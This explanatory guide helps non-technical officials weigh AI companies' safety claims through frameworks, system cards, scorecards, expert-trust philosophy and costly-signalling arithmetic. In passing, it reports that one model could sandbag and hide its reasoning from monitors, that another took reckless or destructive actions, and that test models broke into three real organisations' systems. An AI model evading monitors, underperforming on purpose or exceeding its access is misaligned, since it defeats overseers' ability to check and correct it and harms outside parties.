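# How non-technical policymakers can check AI companies' claims of safety leadership

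## What do AI companies mean when they say they lead on safety?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such models write software, answer research-level science questions and work for days on tasks people set them. Few companies can build one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of safety practices, covers nine leading developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States; Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China; and Mistral in France. (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East lists xAI under its new name, SpaceXAI.) Even fewer companies build the most advanced models. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its flagship model of November 2026, includes no competitors except OpenAI's GPT-6 models and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

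The companies name mostly the same severe risks. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Anthropic lists biological weapons, cyber operations and loss of control. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, the misuse of a model to change people's beliefs and behavior on a large scale in high-stakes settings. At least one of these dangers is already close. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model, given the right tools and access, could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

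"Safety" in this sense excludes many harms. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers only severe risks, and the company handles other harms under separate rules. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that talk of existential risk pushes aside present dangers, such as the military use of AI. An official should therefore ask which harms a company means by "safety."

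Governments have good reason to care about AI companies' safety but limited means to measure it. Testing an unreleased model requires access, which the company controls. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluates some companies' models, but ABC News reported in September 2026 that it began in 2023 as a place where companies could submit models voluntarily. A minister preparing for a meeting will mostly read what the companies have written about themselves.

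### Four different claims

A company that claims to lead on safety may mean that its models behave better, that its procedures are stricter, that it discloses more, or that it does more safety research. It can lead in one of these areas without leading in the others.

The boldest claims are about how models behave. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* called the model "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world". An aligned model, roughly, does what its developers and users intend and stays within the limits they set. In June, Anthropic had claimed "more aligned behavior than models from other developers" for Mythos 5, while admitting that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions and did slightly worse than an earlier Anthropic model. Both companies could have been right at the time, since Astra came out three months after Anthropic made its claim.

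The evidence OpenAI published at the launch supports a narrower claim than "in the world". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated September 3, compared Astra only with the company's own earlier models, chiefly GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra resisted "jailbreaks" (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) better than Sol did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it was flagged about half as often for the more serious kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor. The model had more control over its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read, and it could underperform on purpose without detection when testers pushed it to evade those monitors. OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. Even so, fewer flags are weaker evidence of better behavior when the model has become better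 at avoiding them.

Claims about procedures concern the rules a company sets for itself. On September 22, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) called the new version of Google DeepMind's rules "our most comprehensive approach yet" to severe risks. On April 8, 2026, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described the company's new framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous". Each company was comparing its new rules with its own previous ones. Neither mentioned a competitor, although someone hearing the claim in a meeting could easily think it had. An official can read both versions of a company's rules to see what changed, but this won't show whether staff follow them.

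OpenAI made a claim about disclosure in December 2025, when a spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the company shares its safety frameworks, evaluations and research "to help advance industry standards". Meta's April announcement, which introduced a Safety & Preparedness Report for its Muse Spark model, was also a claim about disclosure. A disclosure can support a company's claim to be open without supporting a claim that its models are getting safer. For example, in its *System Card* (2026), published on September 1 for the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents.

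The same OpenAI spokesperson said that the company invests "heavily in frontier safety research" but gave no amount. Research is the hardest of the four to connect to a product, because a company may study a problem for years without solving it. Sometimes there is a connection. Flynn and colleagues wrote that Google DeepMind's new rules on manipulation built on the company's own research into how AI systems manipulate people. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute objected that "detection is not prevention" and questioned how much the industry's favored lines of research can achieve, including interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

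Some statements to lawmakers make none of these claims in a checkable form. A member of the US House of Representatives asked Anthropic which international norms on the military use of AI should be non-negotiable. In written answers dated September 10, 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company and its head of policy, began by saying that Anthropic "is committed to building responsible and safe AI systems" (Clark, 2025, *Questions for the Record*). A sentence like that describes an intention, and a useful reply is to ask what the company has done that a less committed one would not have.

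### Ahead of rivals, or safe enough

Leading on safety means being ahead of competitors, so a company can lead and still be unsafe if the whole field is doing badly. A company with minimal safety procedures may also pose little risk of severe harm if its model is too weak to cause it.

Companies also make absolute claims, usually when they release a model, that it is safe enough regardless of what competitors are doing. On July 9, 2026, Meta (2026) reported that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the "high risk" threshold before the company added safeguards. (A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a framework requires the company to act.) Meta released the model because it judged that the safeguards cut the remaining risk to "moderate or lower" in every area. In April, Meta (2026) had concluded that catastrophic risks from the first Muse Spark were at "acceptable levels".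 But Meta wrote the standard, assessed its own models against it and made the decisions.

Anthropic works in much the same way. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the November release, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the company gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up, and "Anthropic decides if this crosses a new threshold". He agreed with the company's decision on biological weapons, disagreed with one on AI systems speeding up AI research, and wanted to know what result would have crossed the biology threshold. An official without technical training can ask any company that question.

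Outsiders have proposed stricter standards. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked companies to prove that they can keep the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, the level he says nuclear reactors must meet. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes his complaint that company leaders instead concede the risk might be one in ten, one in five or "even one in three". Even one in ten would be ten million times Russell's limit if it were a yearly risk, but he gave no period for these figures, so the comparison is rough. There is also no agreed method for calculating such a number for an AI system, which is a large part of Russell's point.

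A company can lead its competitors on safety even if its models are not safe enough. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first overall, while its reviewers called the whole industry's efforts against existential risk "entirely inadequate". Anthropic could truthfully tell a minister that it had come first, but the minister could not judge from that whether its models were safe enough.

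### The documents an official will meet

A **safety framework** is a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and a company piloted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy, but it dates from when Anthropic's was at version 2.2, and Anthropic has since moved to version 3. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. Companies choose when to publish new versions. Google DeepMind lists four, from May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. A California law, SB 53, now requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. It exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, as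 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained in a statement supporting it.

A **system card** is the report a company publishes with a new model, describing its tests and safeguards. Google calls it a model card, and Meta's equivalent is the Safety & Preparedness Report. Anthropic's card of September 1, 2026 runs to more than 200 pages but opens with a plain-language summary of the main findings. Companies sometimes release a model without a card. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had done so with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a spokesperson said that a report was "forthcoming". Companies also edit cards after publication. On June 25, 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 card, which had listed the alignment risk as "low" instead of the "very low" given in the body. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated log of changes to its GPT-6 Astra card. Anyone quoting a card should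 note the version's date.

An **external evaluation report** describes tests by people outside the company that built the model. The testers may be private organizations such as METR, or government bodies, generally called AI security institutes, such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. Some testers publish their own findings, but an official will often see only the company's summary. In its September card, for example, Anthropic wrote that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment of how far the model could automate AI research. Anthropic also wrote in the card that it had run most of the evaluations itself.

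In an **incident report**, a company tells the public or a regulator that something went wrong. These reports have no regular schedule because they follow the company's discovery of an event. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during testing, after a misconfiguration left the test environment connected to the internet. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, summarized the disclosure in a letter demanding more detail. Legislators had to start from the company's account because it was the first one.

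A **scorecard** grades several companies on the same list of criteria, called indicators. Outside groups publish scorecards, including the Future of Life Institute, which has issued its index four times since late 2024. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They worked from public documents and a survey that only five companies answered, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the grades don't cover GPT-6 Astra or the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern.

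### The information gap

The companies write all of these documents except the scorecards and some external evaluations, and even the scorecards draw heavily on company material. Each company holds its own test results, the records of what its models did and the internal arguments about whether to release those models. It decides which of these to publish, subject to legal requirements, and usually decides when.

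An AI company also gains from looking careful. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the most advanced models were dangerous and needed independent testing. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies appeared to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. ABC News reported that both companies also needed to raise new capital before listing on the stock market. Companies make safety claims to customers too. Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2, for example, lists safety assurances alongside prices and performance scores. A reputation for caution presumably also helps with hiring, since some of the engineers these companies compete for worry about the technology.

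None of this proves that a company is insincere. That same month, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Such rules would bind OpenAI as well as its competitors, but they could also suit a large company that already does much of what it is asking for. Officials cannot determine a company's motives from the outside, and they only need to know that a careful company and a careless one would both want to claim to lead on safety.

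In a follow-up letter about Anthropic's July incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar called the company's unwillingness to provide information that members of Congress had requested "deeply concerning". By Anthropic's account, the earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The company began reviewing its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. During those three months, Anthropic could have told any government in good faith that it knew of no such incident.

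## What makes evidence trustworthy to someone who cannot judge the technology?

An official who cannot test a model has to decide whom to believe about it. Philosophers have long worried about this problem. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a novice who has no opinion of his own worth relying on and must decide which of two disagreeing experts deserves more trust. A minister is in this position when a company says its new model is safe to release and a critic says it isn't.

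The experts' training gives them a large advantage over the minister on the technical question, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, calls trying to settle it directly "extremely unpromising". The minister can instead judge the experts. For this, Goldman separates "esoteric" statements, which only specialists can assess, from "exoteric" ones, which a novice can check. For example, it takes a specialist to assess whether a model can hide its reasoning from its monitors, but a novice can check whether the company published a system card on the day it released the model.

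### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice can use to judge experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, other experts' appraisals of them, their interests and biases, and their track records. All five also apply to AI companies, though he wasn't writing about them, and each can fail.

A novice usually can't follow the technical steps of an argument but may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman treats this as evidence, though not proof, that the first expert knows more. He puts much less weight on quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give those too. A company's policy staff prepare for meetings with ministers, and often no critic is there to raise objections. An official would learn more by sending the same written objections to the company and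 to a critic, then checking which of them addressed the points.

Agreement among experts seems more solid, but Goldman shows that it can be worth nothing. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add no support to the guru's opinion, even if he is usually right. The same holds for less slavish followers. Suppose a company's chief scientist believes that a model is safe and a second researcher agrees. The value of the second opinion depends on this ratio:

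P(second agrees, given that the first believes it and it is true) ÷ P(second agrees, given that the first believes it and it is false)

A second researcher's agreement with the chief scientist that a model is safe counts only if the researcher would have been less likely to agree had the model been unsafe. If the researcher would agree 80% of the time in either case, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the agreement adds nothing. The same is true at 40%.

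Ten safety researchers who work for the same company and have read the same internal test results may amount to little more than one opinion. A professor who has only read the company's system card doesn't add much either, and an outside group that depends on the company for money has a reason not to disagree. According to Goldman, a second expert can be at least partly independent by reaching the conclusion through a separate route, such as another experiment, or by checking the first expert's reasons for flaws. When a company says that outside experts support its decision, an official can ask what those experts did before they agreed, and who paid them.

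Appraisals by other experts include degrees, professional credentials, ratings, and scorecards of AI companies. Goldman regards appraisal as a form of agreement, because people who award a credential certify that someone shares the methods and basic beliefs of their field. Appraisal can therefore fail in the same way as agreement, especially in a small field where the appraisers may be former colleagues of the people they appraise. A distinguished scientist on the staff is also weak evidence about a particular release, since the scientist may have had no say in it.

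Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have backed more promising drugs or published fewer of their disappointing results, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone lied. But a reader who knows only that a drug company funded a study still has reason to discount its favorable conclusions somewhat. The same caution applies to safety tests that an AI company runs or pays for.

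Almost everyone who can judge a frontier model has some stake in the answer. The developer wants to sell it. A competitor may want to see it delayed, and a campaigning group may have built its reputation on warnings. Goldman warns that a whole research community can exaggerate the strength of its findings to attract funding, in which case consulting more of its members won't help. A known bias is a reason for an official to be careful with a claim, but the claim may still be true.

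Goldman thinks that track records may be the best source of evidence, because statements that only experts can judge at first can become checkable by anyone later. In 2001 only specialists could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some expertise, even if a novice has no idea how it works. AI companies make many statements of this kind. If a company promises to publish a report by June, anyone can check in July whether it did, without technical training.

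Track records are least informative about the worst dangers. A company that took a one-in-twenty risk of catastrophe every year would still have a better than even chance of getting through a decade without one, so its clean record would be partly luck. Past success with one model may also be poor evidence about the next, which can do things its predecessor couldn't. And a company that always publishes its reports on time has usefully shown that it keeps its word about reports, but not that it builds safe models.

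### Anderson on honesty and accountability

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Elizabeth Anderson (2011) proposed how someone with a high school education and access to the web could assess scientists who make public claims. This person should judge the scientists' expertise, their honesty and what she called their epistemic responsibility, meaning whether they answer the evidence and arguments that other qualified people bring against them. The layperson should then check whether the experts who pass these tests agree.

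Anderson ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to the leaders of the field in question. A doctorate in an unrelated science counts for little in this ranking. Many employees of AI companies would rank near the top, but they also have a conflict of interest, which is the first reason Anderson lists for doubting someone's honesty. Her list also includes misleading statistics, quotations out of context and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. An official can look for some of these. For instance, if a company reports only the tests on which its new model did better than the old one, the official can ask about the others.

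Epistemic responsibility is the most useful of Anderson's tests for a meeting with a company, because much of it concerns whether an answer addresses the criticism. Anderson imagines someone who denies evolution and insists that there are no fossils of animals in transition between species. A paleontologist replies with a line of fossils leading from a four-legged animal to the modern whale, and the denier just repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that this doesn't address the evidence. If the denier had objected that two of the animals were reptiles, the objection would have been false, but it would have been an answer. The test can therefore identify people who won't engage with criticism, but not those who engage and get it wrong. A company fails it when an official asks about a particular test result and the company responds by restating its commitment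 to safety.

Anderson also counts it against scientists if they refuse to share data without good reason, describe their methods in too little detail for others to repeat the work, or take their ideas to the press before making the case to other experts. AI companies routinely announce results on their own websites on the day they launch a product. They sometimes have a good reason to withhold details, since a full account of a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon. Even then, they could show the details to a qualified outsider.

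Anderson's main example was climate change, where laypeople could find a consensus with a simple web search. She cites a 2004 survey of the scientific literature in which 75% of papers endorsed human-caused climate change or took it for granted, 25% took no position and none rejected it. Nothing comparable exists for the claim that today's frontier models are safe enough. In such cases, Anderson advises suspending judgment until the experts agree, which suits a citizen better than a minister who has to sign or refuse a contract next week. The minister can still judge whether the company has been honest and has answered its critics, while suspending judgment about the model.

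People who are able to judge experts may still do it poorly. Anderson notes that many Americans rejected the climate consensus even though the evidence for it was easy to find, and she partly blames a tendency to distrust experts whose conclusions are inconvenient. A minister who badly wants an AI company's investment might distrust the company's critics for the same reason.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

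Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk may be sincere, but Quek (2020) points out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that people can't credibly reveal private information when others know they have an incentive to bluff. Careless AI companies have that incentive, so careful ones need to show their care through actions that careless ones would not copy.

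*Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, gives the standard account of how evidence can be trustworthy to someone who can't judge quality directly. Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see the applicant's education. If education is harder or more expensive for less productive people to acquire, it can reveal productivity even when the course taught nothing useful for the job. The difference in difficulty or expense is essential because, as *Signalling (economics)* explains, a signal that everyone acquires in exactly the same way can't distinguish anyone.

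Suppose that a government's trust is worth 2 units to any AI company. A careful company that lets an outside tester publish whatever it finds loses 1 unit, in staff time and some embarrassment. A careless company loses 3, because the tester will probably find something serious. Agreeing leaves the careful company 1 unit ahead and the careless one 1 behind, so only the careful company agrees. If the trust becomes worth 4 units, both companies gain by agreeing, and the government can no longer tell them apart. So as government contracts grow, agreeing to outside testing may stop being evidence that a company is careful.

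In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that penalties that look large today could look trivial compared with what such AI might bring. Likewise, an AI company that expects enormous profits might accept considerable expense or embarrassment to keep a government's trust.

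In 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They define costly signals as statements or actions that will bring the sender a political, reputational or monetary loss if it fails to follow through. Their four types of signal come from Quek's work and differ in when the sender bears the loss and whether it can avoid it.

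| Type of signal | When the sender pays | An AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only after breaking the promise | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens next | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens next | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but the sender can offset them over time | Investment in more interpretable models |

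Some of these examples would cost a careless company no more than a careful one. For example, a rich company can build a testing facility and then ignore the results. Tying hands works only if someone notices a broken promise and penalizes the company for it, which is far from certain when the promise is vague or few people remember it.

OpenAI published a detailed system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and researchers interested in the model's risks received it well. But Imbrie, Daniels and Toner judged it less successful as a signal of the company's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. That release had set off a rush among competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster. An official who read only the system card would have missed ChatGPT's effect on competitors.

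Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The three authors counted the lost revenue as an installment cost and thought it made Anthropic's commitment more credible. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that Anthropic's chief executive has since given a similar account, saying the company lost its lead in consumer AI because of the decision. Outsiders can confirm that Claude came out later, but not how much money Anthropic gave up or whether it had other reasons to wait. Anthropic held back another model in April 2026, when it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to selected partners, as DGI's *The Deferral Trap* recounts.

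Goldman's question about interests also applies to this report, because Toner was on OpenAI's board when it came out. Her position makes the criticism of OpenAI somewhat more believable, since a board member would normally have reason to praise the company.

Some evidence suggests that costly signals persuade people. In Quek's experiments, signals that relied on tied hands, sunk costs or installment costs raised credibility only when the costs were high. Low-cost versions did no better than signals with no cost. Reducible costs raised credibility even when they were low. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament and found that both tied hands and sunk costs affected how they judged another side's resolve. But these experiments come from the study of international conflict, and they measured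 whether people believed a signal, not whether they were right to believe it.

### How far a signal should move a belief

Simple arithmetic can show how informative one signal is compared with another. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 100 careful companies and 100 careless ones. Before an official knows anything else about a company, the chance that it is careful is 50%. Now suppose that 80 of the careful companies and 60 of the careless ones publish a safety framework. Of the 140 companies with a framework, 80 are careful, or 57%. Learning that a company has a framework should therefore raise the official's estimate only slightly, from 50% to 57%.

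Now suppose that 50 of the careful companies and 10 of the careless ones let an outsider publish adverse findings about their models. Of these 60 companies, 50 are careful, so the official's belief that such a company is careful should rise from 50% to 83%. Fewer careful companies do this than publish a framework, but it is much stronger evidence because so few careless companies do it.

Bayes' theorem is the general rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence. In its simplest form, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here, that ratio is the share of careful companies that send the signal divided by the share of careless companies that do. It is 80/60, or about 1.3, for the framework and 50/10, or 5, for the outside findings. The result also depends on the initial belief. An official who thought there was only a 20% chance that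 the company was careful should raise that to 25% after seeing the framework alone, or to 56% after learning about the outside findings alone.

An official can also learn from a missing signal. With the same figures, 60 companies have no framework and 20 of them are careful, so the official's estimate that such a company is careful should fall to 33%. A refusal to let outsiders publish should, on its own, lower the estimate only to 36%, because half of the careful companies also refuse.

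Two signals together may be weaker evidence than they seem. If publishing a framework and allowing outside findings were unrelated within each group of companies, seeing both would raise the belief to 87%. But if every company that allows outside findings also has a framework, the framework adds nothing and the belief stays at 83%, as in Goldman's point about the guru's followers. If a law requires every company to publish a framework, as California now does for the largest developers, the ratio for publishing one falls to 1, and an official would have to look at what the framework contains.

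Nobody knows the real percentages, because there are only a handful of leading companies and no list exists of which ones are careful. Officials can still learn from the arithmetic what to ask about any piece of evidence: how likely would a careless company be to produce the same thing? *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) likewise suggests that regulators could use signaling theory to identify the signals most closely tied to good behavior.

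### Five questions for any signal

Policymakers can ask whether a signal is specific, dated, public, checkable by an outsider, and hard to fake. Two invented statements show how much the answers can differ. One company says, "We work closely with leading experts to keep our models safe." Another says, "In October, a government institute tested the version we are now selling, and it published its findings without our approval."

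Almost any contact with any expert would make the first statement true, so it can never become part of a track record. The second names a tester, a month and a version of the model. If the company had given the institute a different version from the one it sells, the statement would be false, and someone could find out.

Dates matter partly because companies change. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem. A government's credible signal may stop being credible because new people take charge or the same people change their goals. AI companies also replace executives, take on investors and face new competitors. A sacrifice a company made in 2023 is evidence about the company as it was then. An official should ask when the company last did something similar and, for a promise, when it falls due.

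Unlike a private assurance to a minister, a public statement lets critics hold the company to what it said and lets other experts examine the evidence, as Anderson recommends. But publishing everything could reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* lists the tension between transparency, privacy and security among the trade-offs of costly signals. Where full publication would be risky, the company can publish the fact that a test took place and the conclusion, and let an independent body see the rest.

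Whoever checks a company's claims needs enough access to catch a false one. Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, wants outsiders to be confident that a developer's statements about its tests and safeguards are "complete and accurate". He cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal to show how hard it can be to verify safety even for cars, and he warns that an AI company could deceive auditors by choosing which model to show them. But Brundage thinks the problem may be solvable, because inspectors have checked nuclear sites and chemical factories without exposing all their secrets. He proposes paying whistleblowers who reveal false claims, so that companies expect to be caught.

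Officials should give the most weight to how hard a signal is to fake, since a company risks nothing by making a specific, dated and public promise if breaking it has no consequences. The amount of money spent is a poor guide, because a large company can easily afford an expensive research center, while a small and careful one may be unable to pay for a single outside evaluation. Officials should therefore ask what a careless company of the same size would lose by sending the same signal. If it made the second invented statement, it would probably lose control over whether its worst test results are published.

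## What does a published safety framework commit a company to, and who can enforce it?

Because a company writes its own safety framework, an official has to check exactly what the company has promised. The wording determines whether an outsider could ever show that the company broke a promise, and even then the company would face consequences only if the law imposes them.

Most frameworks have the same parts. When METR compared twelve in December 2025, all included safeguards for releasing a model and plans for updating the document. Nine set capability thresholds. Eight gave conditions under which the company would stop developing a model, while Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI gave none. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since replaced the versions that METR quoted. Their older clauses still show how companies write such rules, but anyone who wants to hold a company to a clause needs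 the current text.

### One framework, step by step

OpenAI begins by choosing which risks to track. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, the one METR quoted, had three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (models that speed up the development of better models). Google DeepMind's list at the time also included harmful manipulation and misalignment, while Cohere's included malware and illegal discrimination. A risk left off the list has no threshold, so none of the later steps apply to it.

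For each category, OpenAI describes specific ways a model could lead to severe harm. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews and approves these "threat models".

The company then sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" if it could create a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent". In biology, a High model can give novices with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is useful because if the company compared each model only with the previous one, many small improvements could add up to a large danger without any of them seeming meaningful. A model is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to the right equipment,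 it could make a regulated or new biological agent from start to finish without human help.

Before OpenAI releases a model that reaches the High threshold, it must have "robust and effective safeguards" against misuse, and it must have security controls while it is still developing the model. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, the safeguards must also be in place during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. An unreleased model can still do damage if someone steals it or if the company's staff lose control of it.

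In its safety framework, OpenAI says it will not deploy models that "reach a High capability threshold" until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". This is a firm promise to delay release if the safeguards aren't ready, but OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient for its own product.

OpenAI, like the other eleven companies, also plans to revise its framework over time, so a company that reaches an inconvenient threshold could change the threshold. It might have good scientific reasons, which an outsider would want to see.

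Officials can't safely assume that one company's risk labels mean the same thing at another. Microsoft and OpenAI both had levels named High and Critical, but Microsoft classed a model that made it much easier for a "low-skilled actor" to develop and use a known weapon as Critical, whereas OpenAI classed help to novices with known threats as High. OpenAI's novice has some technical background, so the two definitions may not describe the same person. Anthropic numbered its thresholds. CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) concerned help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and CBRN-4 concerned help to state weapons programs. All three companies relied on words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "substantially", and none of these definitions included a numerical cutoff.

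### Firm clauses and discretionary ones

A framework clause can be firm in one respect and loose in another. Four of the clauses METR quoted in December 2025 show the range.

| Company | What it promised | When the promise applied | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "We do not deploy" | The model reaches High | When risks are "sufficiently minimized" |
| Meta | "we will stop development" | The model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Whether Meta can reduce the risk |
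| Amazon | To "apply appropriate safeguards" | Tests show that the model has crossed a threshold | Which safeguards are appropriate |
| xAI | Procedures it "may utilize" | When xAI chooses | Whether to do anything |

xAI's clause is the easiest to misjudge. METR noted that xAI, unlike most of the others, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, and numbers look like something an outsider can check. But the framework introduced its thresholds, metrics and procedures as ones that xAI "may utilize". This is discretionary language, wording that leaves the company free not to act. Under that sentence alone, the company could miss a published number, do nothing about it and still have kept its word. OpenAI's clause had no number but included a definite duty, and if OpenAI released a High model with no safeguards at all, anyone could see that it had broken the promise.

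Some commitments leave the details for later. Magic, which builds coding models, committed to "developing detailed dangerous capability evaluations" before it deployed its most advanced models. An outsider could later check whether the evaluations existed, but couldn't judge them in advance.

This invented clause is firm throughout: "We will not release a model that lets more than 10% of untrained volunteers complete this laboratory task until an outside tester has confirmed that our safeguards block it. Our chief risk officer will decide and will publish the reasons." It includes a measurement, a duty, an outside check and a person who must answer for the decision. A specialist might think 10% is far too high, but a minister could still tell whether the company had followed its rule.

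### What the frameworks leave unsaid

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organization SaferAI, assesses twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It concludes that the frameworks might work better as a company's internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account.

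None of the companies clearly defined how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to state a risk tolerance in terms of probability and severity (for illustration, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that kills a thousand people). The thresholds they found used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company's choice of safeguards implies a tolerance even if the company never states one, but outsiders can't easily dispute an unstated tolerance or notice when the company relaxes it.

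Stelling and colleagues also often couldn't tell from the frameworks who had the final say or a veto. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. Only Anthropic described in detail a position similar to an executive risk officer. Seven of the twelve companies received no credit for involving internal auditors. If a framework doesn't name a decision-maker, an official doesn't know whom to ask about a disputed release, and people inside the company may find it harder to resist commercial pressure.

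Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. One company could release a model with weak safeguards because a competitor's model is equally dangerous, and the competitor could then cite this release to justify weakening its own safeguards. Both could follow their frameworks while the whole industry became less careful. Meta's older framework might have allowed something similar, since its thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A reasonable argument for such comparisons is that withholding one more model may prevent little harm if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. But that argument is weaker if the next company uses the new release to justify its own.

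Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Without a change log that records what the company changed and why, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is a sensible correction or a retreat from the commitment.

The same researchers found little in the frameworks about dangers that companies had not already listed, and the plans for preventing loss of control mostly described research still to be done. Stelling and colleagues looked for written commitments and acknowledged that these might not match what companies do. A company might break its commitments, or it might be careful but unwilling to promise everything it does.

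### The case for flexible wording

Companies have a serious reason to avoid firm rules. They are trying to plan for abilities that no model has yet, and a test that is informative this year may be too easy for next year's models. A company that had promised to keep using one test might then have to break its promise or run a useless test. Microsoft defended its descriptive, rather than numerical, thresholds by saying that they "offer important flexibility" while people are still learning how to assess these risks. Stelling and colleagues accepted that discretion may be practical given the technical uncertainty.

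They also gave a reason not to rely on it for long. Aviation and similar industries improved their rules gradually by learning from accidents, but some AI accidents could be irreversible or worldwide, leaving no chance to learn from them. Companies would then have to choose safeguards before they knew exactly what the danger was.

The case for flexibility is strongest for thresholds and tests, where the science is unsettled. A company can still name the person who makes the final decision and keep a list of changes to its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that the gap between the best existing practice and typical practice was widest in governance, and suggested that companies could borrow governance arrangements from other industries. An official can reasonably accept a vague threshold if the company explains it well, but should be less patient with a company that won't say who makes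 the final decision.

### Three state laws in the United States

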